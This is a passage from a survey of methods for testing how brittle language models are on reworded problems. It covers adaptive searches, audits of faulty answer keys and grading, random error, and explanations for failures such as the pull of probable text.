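Over 15 rounds, the search tries up to 3,840 versions (15 × 16 × 16) of one template. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the versions the search kept was zero for the median template.

Mondorf and colleagues compared all the problem versions tried during the search with an equal number of random ones. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.6% lower on the search's versions than on the original GSM8K problems, and 9.7% lower on the random ones. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 9.0% lower on the search's versions and 2.2% lower on the random ones. The search lowered scores by up to five times as much as random sampling did.

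A model can fail most of a group of versions even when its average score hardly changes. Llama 3.1 70B looked the most robust, with a drop of only 2.3%, but on the 5% of versions with the largest distances, it solved just 42%. Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% on its own hardest 5%.

The team suggests that the drops reflect reliance on superficial cues, and possibly contamination. Harder arithmetic is another possible explanation, as it was for GSM-Symbolic, because the search can choose awkward numbers. The team read some of the solutions and found mostly small arithmetic slips in versions with medium distances, but often severe reasoning errors in those with the largest distances. A search that varied only the names and foods would help separate these explanations.

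The distances were also useful for choosing training data. The team sorted versions that Llama 3.1 8B had failed into three equal groups by distance, trained a separate copy of the model on each group, and then tested the copies on other templates.

| Training data | All test versions | Hardest third of the model's original failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 0% |
| Failures with small distances | 72.9% | 36.8% |
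| Failures with medium distances | 81.1% | 53.4% |
| Failures with large distances | 83.0% | 85.7% |

All the training examples were failures, so the distance must measure something beyond whether an answer is wrong.

The evidence covers only older open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The Mahalanobis distance and the score in step 3 both require access to a model's internals. The Levenshtein distance requires only the written solution, so a tester could adapt the method to a closed model by using that distance and replacing the step 3 score, though Mondorf and colleagues did not try this.

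### New topics or more of the same

LPDS is limited to the template that someone wrote for it. Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM has a language model write new questions on any topic. It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model failed and extends them with two kinds of search.

A **macro** search looks for new weak spots. It groups the questions asked so far by topic, shows the question writer one from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. A **micro** search changes details of one question the model failed, such as a name or a property, to see whether the failure recurs.

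To divide its budget between them, ProbeLLM gives each search a score and picks the higher one:

score = e/n + β √(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of questions a search has produced, e is how many of them the model failed, and N is the total number of questions from both searches. The first part rewards success so far, the second favours whichever search has had fewer tries, and the constant β sets the balance between them.

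Suppose β = 1, the micro search has produced ten questions and five failures, and the macro search has produced two questions and no failures. The micro search scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 and the macro search scores 0 + 1.11 = 1.11, so the macro search goes next even though it has found no failures. If the model answers that question correctly too, the scores become 1.01 and 0.92, and the micro search goes next.

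The same rule then selects which earlier question to build on. Since each new question builds on an earlier one, the questions form a tree, and the method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The writer can run Python code or search the web to find the correct answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's response matches that answer.

### From failure cases to failure modes

A list of a hundred wrong answers is hard to learn from, so ProbeLLM groups similar failures. For each failure, GPT-5.2 writes a short description of the error. A second model converts the question and description together into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar lists, and a clustering program finds dense groups of these lists. Clustering the questions alone would group them by subject, but a model can get two chemistry questions wrong for unrelated reasons.

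A language model then describes each group's failure mode. It receives a few typical failures from the middle of the group and several from the edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

Successes on similar questions help narrow down the cause of a group of failures. Suppose the failed questions about Amy all involve a line of 100 people and a mixture of "in front of" and "behind". The failures alone can't rule out the length of the line as the sole cause, but a correct answer about a line of 100 people that used only "in front of" would.

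The clustering program found no group for 37% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### How real are the failures?

The main test gave each model 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B failed 86% of the questions derived from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and DeepSeek V3.2 failed 36%. In a comparison of OpenAI models on four of the benchmarks, GPT-3.5 failed 75% of its questions in 16 groups, and GPT-5.2 failed 29% in five groups.

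These rates, which come from a search for failures and not from ordinary use, also depend on the model that writes the questions.

| Tested model | Failures when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote | Failures when Llama 3.3 70B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues take this table as a sign that the method works with different writers. But Llama 3.3 70B is the weaker writer, so we would expect it to have more trouble finding questions that GPT-5.2 can't answer. Faulty questions or answers could explain at least part of its apparent success.

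Human auditors judged 93.6% of the reference answers to ProbeLLM's questions correct. If the other 6.4% were wrong, and GPT-5.2's test had the same error rate, wrong reference answers could account for up to about a fifth of the model's 29% failure rate.

Many of the genuine failures are not brittleness either. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy, and a model may fail such a question because it does not know the subject. The micro search comes closer to testing brittleness, but its small changes can alter the answer and the facts needed to find it.

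### Rewriting until a panel fails

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* introduced AgentGAN in October 2026. AgentGAN keeps the task and the answer fixed and rewrites only the problem statement. Each problem asks for a computer program, so tests can check the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the statements and competes against a panel of four code-writing models.

In each round, the panel of models tries to solve the current statement. Another model reads the successful attempts and names the shortcut they used, such as recognising a textbook phrase. The writer then rewrites the statement to remove that shortcut. It might move the problem to a new setting, leave the goal until the end, state a limit indirectly, or add a true condition that doesn't affect the answer. The process stops when every panel model has failed at least once, or after ten rounds.

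The writer could win easily by making the problem unsolvable. Each draft therefore has to pass several validity checks:

- A reference program must produce the stated output for every example in the draft.
- Any added condition must hold for all the original test inputs.
- A model outside the panel must solve the draft.
- The text must keep every numerical limit and must not name the problem type or the method.
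- A model from another company must rate the draft as clear, complete, natural and faithful to the original.

Three students then compared 480 of the accepted statements with the originals and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful. The team removed those 20. If the rate is the same among the unchecked statements, about 70 of the 2,114 statements in the benchmark are unfaithful.

### Easy problems with hard twins

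The benchmark, P2NPCBench, pairs problems that look alike but differ greatly in computational difficulty. For example, a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no rivals sit together. If Amy sits at the first table, all her rivals must sit at the second, their rivals must sit at the first, and so on, until everyone has a seat or two rivals end up together. The time this takes grows only modestly with the number of guests, so the problem belongs to P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

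With three tables, each of Amy's rivals can sit at either of the two tables where she isn't, and the choices multiply. This version is NP-complete, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of guests. A model that recognises a seating problem and writes the usual two-table program will get the three-table version wrong.

There are 12 such pairs of problems. Twelve models each wrote one program per statement, which had to pass every test to count as a solution. They solved 63.8% of the polynomial statements and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, solved 94.4% and 68.4%. Kimi K3, which took no part in the rewriting and was not one of the twelve, solved 87% and 37%.

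Slow programs account for little of the gap. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased accuracy on the NP-complete statements only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Crashes caused 44.1% of the failed tests on these statements, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or incomplete code. About a fifth of the failures therefore reveal little about whether the model understood the problem, because the program could not run.

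The effect of the rewriting is clearer from a comparison of each original statement with its final version.

| Problems | Original statement | Final rewrite | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

Before any rewriting, models scored 24.6 points lower on the NP-complete problems than on the easy ones, and much of that gap is probably due to ordinary difficulty. Rewriting narrowed the gap to 14.5 points because it lowered scores more on the easy problems. The team infers that models had partly relied on familiar textbook wording to solve those.

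That inference is plausible, but the rewritten statements are long, averaging 378 words, and some are meant to obscure the task. A model may fail to extract the problem from the story rather than fail to solve it, much as models did with scrambled text. The size of the drop on NP-complete problems is also uncertain, because the 41.9% on final rewrites is higher than the 35.4% average over all versions, although the final versions should be the hardest.

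### Learning from past mistakes

AgentGAN aims at the shortcuts of a whole panel of models, while *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to study a single target. This evaluator reads a sample of the questions that the target got right and wrong, along with the target's reasoning. It writes a profile of the target's weaknesses, writes a new question to test that profile, and revises the profile based on the result.

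For GPT-4o mini, the profile on legal reasoning included long clauses with several exceptions and clauses that look alike but differ in wording. Information about past mistakes made the new questions harder. Adding the target model's written reasoning made questions about merger agreements harder still, but not questions about common misconceptions.

One of the team's tests needs no answer key. Asked to forecast events, a model should obey the rule

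P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, the model must put the chance that the party does both at 20%. A model that answers 30% has contradicted itself, whatever happens. The tested models were about twice as inconsistent on questions from the adaptive search as on an existing set of questions.

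A judge model rejected between 40% and 70% of the proposed questions as invalid or too easy, and a check for near-duplicates removed another 20% to 50%. Twenty people reviewed 20 of the questions about misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge every time, although pairs of reviewers agreed only 71% of the time. One published question is about the shape of a falling raindrop, and its answer options include both "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Either answer is defensible, because large drops flatten into a bun shape and small ones stay round.

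### Guessing the cause first

In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) guide the search with hypotheses about why a model fails. Llama 3.3 70B attempted each problem in the MATH benchmark five times, and the researchers kept the problems it missed every time, which filters out most random errors. Another model proposed hypotheses about which topics caused the failures. The researchers ranked these hypotheses by how well they matched the record of right and wrong answers, and generated new problems from the best ones.

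The most successful hypothesis was that the model struggles with modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), divisibility and properties of integers. Llama solved 45% of the 20 problems based on it, compared with 77% of MATH. A model with a true success rate of 77% would score that low only about once in 500 tries, so the weakness is probably real, even though this was the lowest of ten results.

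The other nine results are less impressive. On six of the ten sets, Llama scored 90% or more, so problems aimed at its supposed weaknesses were easier for it than the original benchmark. Each set had only 20 problems, so one problem changes the score by 5 points.

Fu and colleagues also warn that their hypotheses describe correlations. Problems about remainders may have awkward wording or need long solutions, and either could cause the failures. A tester could check the effect of wording by rewording the failed problems while keeping the mathematics the same.

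### Putting models and questions on one scale

The methods so far treat a failure as a yes-or-no event. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a test taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − d)</sup>).

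The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. It falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder, and to 12% if it is two units harder.

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions, to measure each question's difficulty while accounting for each language model's ability. When every language model answers every question, however, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many language models missed each one. It also estimates how much harder one question is than another, which the count does not.

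The difficulty of a new question can't be estimated from models' answers, because no model has answered it yet. The team therefore trained a small network to predict from the text which of two questions is harder, and used its predictions to train a model that rewrites questions. This model received one reward when the network predicted that a rewrite was harder than the original, and another when GPT-5-mini classified the rewrite as correct.

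Rewrites of 70 competition problems lowered scores by an average of 21.73% relative to each model's original score, so a model that had solved 80% would solve about 63%. Models as strong as GPT-5 lost accuracy too. But the rewriting changes the logic of the problems by adding constraints and makes them harder by design, so we would expect lower scores even from a model that isn't brittle. The rewriting model also learns what is hard for models in general, and the process does not adapt to the particular model under test.

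### Predicting brittleness without changing the problem

All these searches require many answers from a model. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (November 2026) used a single reading of each original problem to try to predict which solved ones are brittle. They entered a competition whose organisers had already tested models on seven kinds of rewrite. A solved problem counted as robust if no kind of rewrite lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and as "spurious" if any kind lowered it by at least 25 points.

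The researchers used a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal state. They trained it on 497 competition problems to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem. The probe needed no information about which problems were brittle. They then predicted that problems with short expected reasoning would be robust.

| Method | 34 labelled cases | 14 hidden cases | 21 hidden cases with a larger model added |
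|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem, chosen per model | 18 right | 9 right | 12 right |
| Length of the problem text | 24 right | not tested | 12 right |
| Probe | 28 right | 10 right | 14 right |

The advantage on the hidden cases is only one or two problems. The advantage is larger on the 34 labelled cases, but they are not a fair test because the team had used them to decide that short reasoning should count as a sign of robustness.

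On another set of 137 solved problems, from MATH, the relation reversed, and easier problems were more often brittle. The AUC for "easier problems are more robust" was 0.35, compared with 0.88 on the competition problems. The test itself may partly explain the reversal, because a model has more chances to fail a problem that is rewritten in more ways. Rewrites that moved a problem to a new setting decided most of the MATH labels, and the organisers had applied them to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest.

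The labels also mix two abilities, handling new wording and checking a problem's premises. Six kinds of rewrite keep the answer the same, while the seventh adds a contradiction, so the right response is that no solution exists. In a small sample of competition problems, the seventh kind was the most common reason for the label "spurious". In a separate test on contradictory problems, one of the models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. A probe that predicts these labels may therefore be predicting whether a model checks the premises rather than whether it handles new wording.

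### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to the tested model | Work required | How it checks new problems | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDS | Internal states, or text with changes to the search | Up to 3,840 answers per template | The template's formula | Failing versions, ranked by distance |
| ProbeLLM | Text only | Under $0.10 per question | Code, web search and a judge model | Failures grouped into described modes |
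| AgentGAN | Text only | Up to ten rounds with several models | Reference programs and model ratings | Rewritten statements that defeat a panel |
| Task elicitation | Text, ideally with reasoning | About a million input tokens for 40 questions | A judge model | Questions and a profile of weaknesses |
| Error hypotheses | Text only | Five attempts at each benchmark problem, then new problems | Agreement of three models, and people | Topics that go with failure |
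| RIDE | Text only | 70,000 answers to build the difficulty scale | GPT-5, then people | Harder problems |
| Brittleness probe | Internal states | One reading per problem, after training | Makes no new problems | A prediction for each solved problem |

ProbeLLM and LPDS are hard to compare on cost because they produce different things. At the prices Huang and colleagues report, 500 ProbeLLM questions cost less than $50. One LPDS search needs thousands of answers for a single template, but each answer can be checked against a reliable key. The key is reliable because a person wrote the template, and the number of answers does not include that work.

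The more freely a search can change the questions, the less valid they tend to be. LPDS can change only what the template allows, and AgentGAN must preserve outputs that a program can check. ProbeLLM and task elicitation can find weaknesses that nobody thought to build a template for, but they depend more on models to write and judge the questions.

Searching across new topics also makes it harder to tell brittleness from inability. LPDS and AgentGAN start from a problem and preserve its solution, so a failure on the new version can count as brittleness if the model reliably solves the original. When ProbeLLM finds a failure on a new topic, the tester still has to look for an easier wording of the same problem that the model can solve.

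Profiles, hypotheses and described modes are testable explanations, not established causes. If ProbeLLM reports that a model fails when a long line mixes "in front of" with "behind", a tester can write a template for that case, vary the length and the wording separately, and ask each version several times. If the model fails the mixed wording even on short lines, the description was wrong about length.

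## How can a model's failure be told from a faulty test?

When a model's answer is marked wrong, the model may have reasoned badly, but the answer key may also be wrong, the question may have two reasonable readings, or the grading software may have rejected a correct answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed only 19 to the model. In 194 cases the question or its answer key was faulty, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no marks for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

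If faults in the test cause most failures on well-known benchmarks, they could also cause failures on rewritten problems, which fewer people have checked.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) investigated how many errors on older, easier benchmarks are real model failures. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models of January 2025. For all but one benchmark, they then inspected by hand every question that at least one model had missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls".

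| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Estimates of how much of GSM8K is faulty vary with the method. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected 9% of their sample, although their summary gives 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) found faults in about 2% of 1,000 problems (11 wrong answer keys and 9 ambiguous questions), but it checked only the problems where the answer from a single model, o3, differed from the key.

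Models still made errors on the cleaned tests. OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, missed 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions and 5 of the 195 Winograd questions. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models did not identify "it" as the coffee.

Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then "rounded up" to 738. The team wrote more problems of this kind, and the model made the same mistake on 20% of those whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first more than 85% of the time. These are real failures, because the models' own working often contained the right answer.

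### Which failures are most likely to be false?

Repeating a question helps rule out random error, but it does not reveal a wrong answer key, because the key marks the right answer wrong every time. A tester who keeps only the questions a model misses on every attempt will therefore collect faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues selected questions this way on four of their six benchmarks, which helps explain why so few of the errors were the model's. Fu and colleagues' search has the same weakness because it started from problems that Llama had missed five times out of five.

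Agreement between models is no more reliable as a sign that a failure is real. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions that twelve models had answered. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, found a fault in 59 of these questions, and a second review upheld its judgement.

In that audit, the auditor also received 60 questions that every model had solved, mixed in with the rest, and did not know which were which. The other two audits mostly lack this check. A reviewer who inspects only the questions that models failed can find only the faults that lowered the models' scores. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in an earlier run. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the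 model had scored zero on those 86 questions again, dropping them would have raised its score to 82%. The correction therefore depends entirely on whether the physicists were right to reject those questions, and faults among the questions the model passed could have gone unnoticed.

Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems, is more convincing. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered them, then repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% before the changes to 87.2% after, with the same grader.

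### What a wrong key does to a pair of versions

A wrong answer key affects a brittleness test differently from an ordinary benchmark. If the key to an original problem is wrong and an answer-preserving rewrite inherits it, a model that solves both versions correctly will be marked wrong on both. This lowers its accuracy but leaves its invariance at 100%. Inherited mistakes therefore can't explain why a model seems to solve an original and fail its rewrite, but mistakes introduced during rewriting can, which is why AgentGAN's checks on every new draft matter.

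Errors inherited from an older benchmark can still distort average scores. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many generated variants. Golsefid made about 40 answer-preserving tests from each of 100 GSM8K problems, so one wrong original answer would have made about 40 tests faulty, though Golsefid describes the original answers as verified.

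### Failures that come from the grading

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way testers grade answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. On multiple-choice questions, the usual software counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without using a written answer. The team compared this method with a judge model that checked whether each written answer matched the answer key.

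On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the first method, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation across instructions was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge. The average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

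On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge model's, so a judge model is not the only remedy.

People also graded a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 sets of instructions or wrong under all 12. The figure was 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 68% on MATH. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions hardly matter. But on the other 27%, the result changed at least once, even with human graders. The team did not repeat identical prompts, so nobody knows how many of these results would have changed even with the same instructions.

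### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached the opposite conclusion, that even frontier models are sensitive to harmless changes. They altered the text of eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. The table shows how many points models lost on the multiple-choice sets under the most damaging change in each group.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
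|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, missing words, stray spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Picking the worst change in each group overstates the loss from a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to stray spaces, but an average of 3.2 points across the six changes in that group. The typing errors were also heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of being altered.

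Grading may account for some of the losses. The software accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put it inside a particular tag, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. The GSM8K results are even more suspicious. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the unaltered problems in Brittlebench, but Vendrow and colleagues found that it missed just 7 of 274 cleaned ones. Adding a persona or similar text raised its Brittlebench score to 65.6%, which suggests the test was partly measuring how the model presented its answers.

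On a set of programming tasks, altering the words in the prompts cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied broken words from the prompt into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r", which can't run. A user would want a model to correct the broken words, but copying them is not a failure of reasoning.

The best evidence against the grading objection is a further analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, which covered three of the most damaging changes and left out questions where the software could not find an answer. The model still lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning. With tens of thousands of questions, chance can't explain an average drop that large. Badly damaged text therefore probably lowers this model's accuracy by two or three points.

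The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around a question, while Romanou and colleagues mostly damaged the question itself. Most of the models in Brittlebench lost about a point or less on clean paraphrases.

Even a small change in grading can shift a score by as much as these losses. When *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored the same 198 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting only explicit final answers, the score fell from 80.8% to 77.3%.

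### A brittleness score that needs care

Brittlebench also reports the share of a model's variation that comes from changes to the prompt. For each question and version, let Y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance of Y has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

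The brittleness score can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model solves 98 of 100 questions in every version and the other two in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%. The variance between questions is 0.0049 and the variance within them is 0.0050, so its brittleness score, the within-question share of the total, is 51%. The score also includes random error, because the team ran each version only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

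### A 10% drop from nothing

Random error can look like brittleness even when the key and the grading are perfect. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems with probability 0.9, whatever the wording. A tester runs the whole set twice without changing anything. These are the expected results:

| First run | Problems | Right on second run | Wrong on second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 810 | 90 |
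| Wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |

In the second run, the model solves 90% of the 100 problems that it missed the first time and 90% of the 900 that it solved, even though the first run made the missed problems look harder. It now misses 90 problems that it had solved before, but its accuracy is 90% in both runs. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for extreme results is usually less extreme when measured again.

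Many brittleness tests start from problems that the model has already solved. If the tester above had reworded those 900 problems before the second run, the new wording would have appeared to cause a 10% drop. To avoid this mistake, the tester can also rerun the problems in their original wording. If the model then scores 90% on the originals and 85% on the rewrites, the rewording accounts for only 5 of the 15 points lost.

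The effect grows when missing any one of several rewrites counts as a failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 399 questions that a Qwen model had solved once and rewrote each in six ways. The model failed at least one rewrite of 93 questions, or 23%. A model with a 4.3% chance of missing any question, however worded, would also fail at least one of six rewrites about 23% of the time (1 − 0.957<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.23).

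In this case, though, chance is probably not the whole explanation. The paper combines a measure of how far a rewrite shifts the model's internal state with a measure of how strongly the model amplifies that shift. When the model failed one rewrite of a question and solved another, the combined measure was higher for the failed one in 81% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were purely random.

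### Repeating the same prompt

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove random error. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems from MATH at temperature 0. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so 7.5% of the results changed. One cause is that servers process several requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. When the team sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the share of results that changed fell from 8% to 2%.

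Results can also mislead when a model gets many attempts per problem. The team gave a model 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, then another 128 without changing the model. In the second round, it solved seven of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each exactly once. If the model had been trained between the rounds, someone could easily have reported these as seven new abilities.

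Requiring two successes instead of one would have removed all seven false gains, but the same rule produced false gains in other repeat runs. Xu and colleagues instead pooled 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem. They tested whether each problem's later success rate was higher than chance would explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. The method detected no gains in repeat runs of the unchanged model that were left out of the pool. The same approach would work for brittleness, with rewritten problems in place of a newly trained model.

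### What a search can and can't establish

An adaptive search can prove that failures exist, but it takes a random sample to show how common they are. If the search finds 16 of the 2,096 versions of the cook problem that a model reliably fails, then the model fails at least 0.8% of them, but the true share could be 1% or 50%.

A tester needs new problems to measure a suspected weakness, because the problems that raised the suspicion tend to overstate the failure rate. Suppose a model fails 30% of the problems in every family, and a tester tries three problems from each family and keeps the families where the model fails at least two. About 22% of the families would be kept by chance, with apparent failure rates of 67% or 100%. On new problems from those families, the model would fail about 30%.

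*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) shows how to avoid this. For one part of the test, the researchers kept families in which Claude Sonnet 5 had failed at least two of three trial problems. They then generated new problems with different numbers and fixed the set before testing any model on it. Using new problems keeps luck in the trial results from biasing the estimate for each family, but the families are still not typical, because the researchers chose ones in which Sonnet 5 had often failed.

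*M-GATE* (2026), a test of whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, addresses that second problem. Each of its main questions had fooled at least two of five models, and models scored close to chance on them. The researchers also tested models on 541 questions left out of the final selection. They concluded that the scores were low because the selected questions were difficult, not because the models were generally unable to spot errors.

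Building a test from one model's failures can also make comparisons between models unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warned that such a test may overstate the difficulty for that model relative to others.

### When are two versions equally hard?

Two versions of a question can have the same answer and still differ in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. In one kind of failure, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than". The check tested whether a question could still be answered, but not how hard it was to read when half the words contained typing errors.

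To test reasoning fairly, a rewritten question should have calculations as hard as the original's, text about as easy to read, and the same chance of guessing the answer. Many of the tests described so far break at least one of these conditions by using larger numbers, scrambled text or extra options. In others, some failures have causes unrelated to difficulty, such as refusals, strict output limits and puzzles with no solution.

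A tester can remove some of these differences by generating both versions from one template. If the same random numbers go into both, the arithmetic is identical, and if neither version has been published, the model can't have memorised either. A consistent difference in scores must then come from the wording. Any reader might find that wording harder, which is a reason to test people too.

### How people do on the same problems

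Few researchers have given people both the original and the altered version of a problem. In Liu and colleagues' test, people scored only slightly lower on questions with combined options than on ordinary questions, while models scored far lower.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found much closer agreement between people and models on everyday reasoning. Both groups answered pairs of questions, some differing by a single word, and the change could raise or lower accuracy for both. Their errors were also similar. In 15 of 22 comparisons, Gemma 4 12B's answers matched those of individual people about as well as people's answers matched one another's. A drop in accuracy on a reworded question therefore doesn't by itself show that a model reasons differently from people.

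Human scores also depend on the test conditions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that 120 people answered questions about short statements. Those who could not look back at the statement were right 73.0% of the time, below GPT-4's 81% and o1's 100%. Those who could reread it did better. Letting people reread seems the fairer comparison, because a model keeps the whole text available while it answers, though the paper treats answering without rereading as more natural.

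Testing people on the same questions helps show whether a rewritten question is harder than the original and whether a weakness is specific to models. This comparison matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a model that changes its answer when a user changes one word is unreliable for that user, even if many people would make the same mistake.

### What a claim of brittleness should report

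- Who checked the questions and keys, and whether they also checked questions that the model got right.
- The grading rule, with refusals, unfinished answers and unreadable answers counted separately from wrong ones.
- The model version, reasoning effort, temperature, token limit and number of attempts.
- How often the result changes when the tester repeats the identical prompt.
- The share of pairs on which the model was right both times, wrong both times, or right only once.
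- How the tester chose the problems, and the failure rate on new ones.
- Evidence that the versions are equally hard, ideally including results from people.
- Margins of error that don't count 50 versions of one problem as 50 separate problems.

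## Why do these failures occur, and what does training change?

Two models can fail the same reworded problem for different reasons. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for such failures, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Recall of familiar problems | High scores on problems like those in the training data, and a sharp drop when the problem changes |
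| Preference for probable text | More errors when the right answer is unusual, and wrong answers that look more ordinary than the right ones |
| Losing track in long working | More errors as the number of steps grows, even on familiar problems |
| Random sampling error | Different results on repeated attempts, and no more errors after rewording than after repeating the same prompt |

One failure can have several of these causes. For example, a model that loses track halfway through a calculation may give a familiar answer instead.

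### The pull of probable text

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training affects even tasks that have nothing to do with predicting text. They expected models to do better when the task is common online, when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text.

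Several of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. GPT-4's results followed the prediction:

| Task | What varied | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
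| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers fit the explanation too. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A rule from probability theory shows how this can happen:

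chance of an answer ∝ how common the answer is × how well it fits the text.

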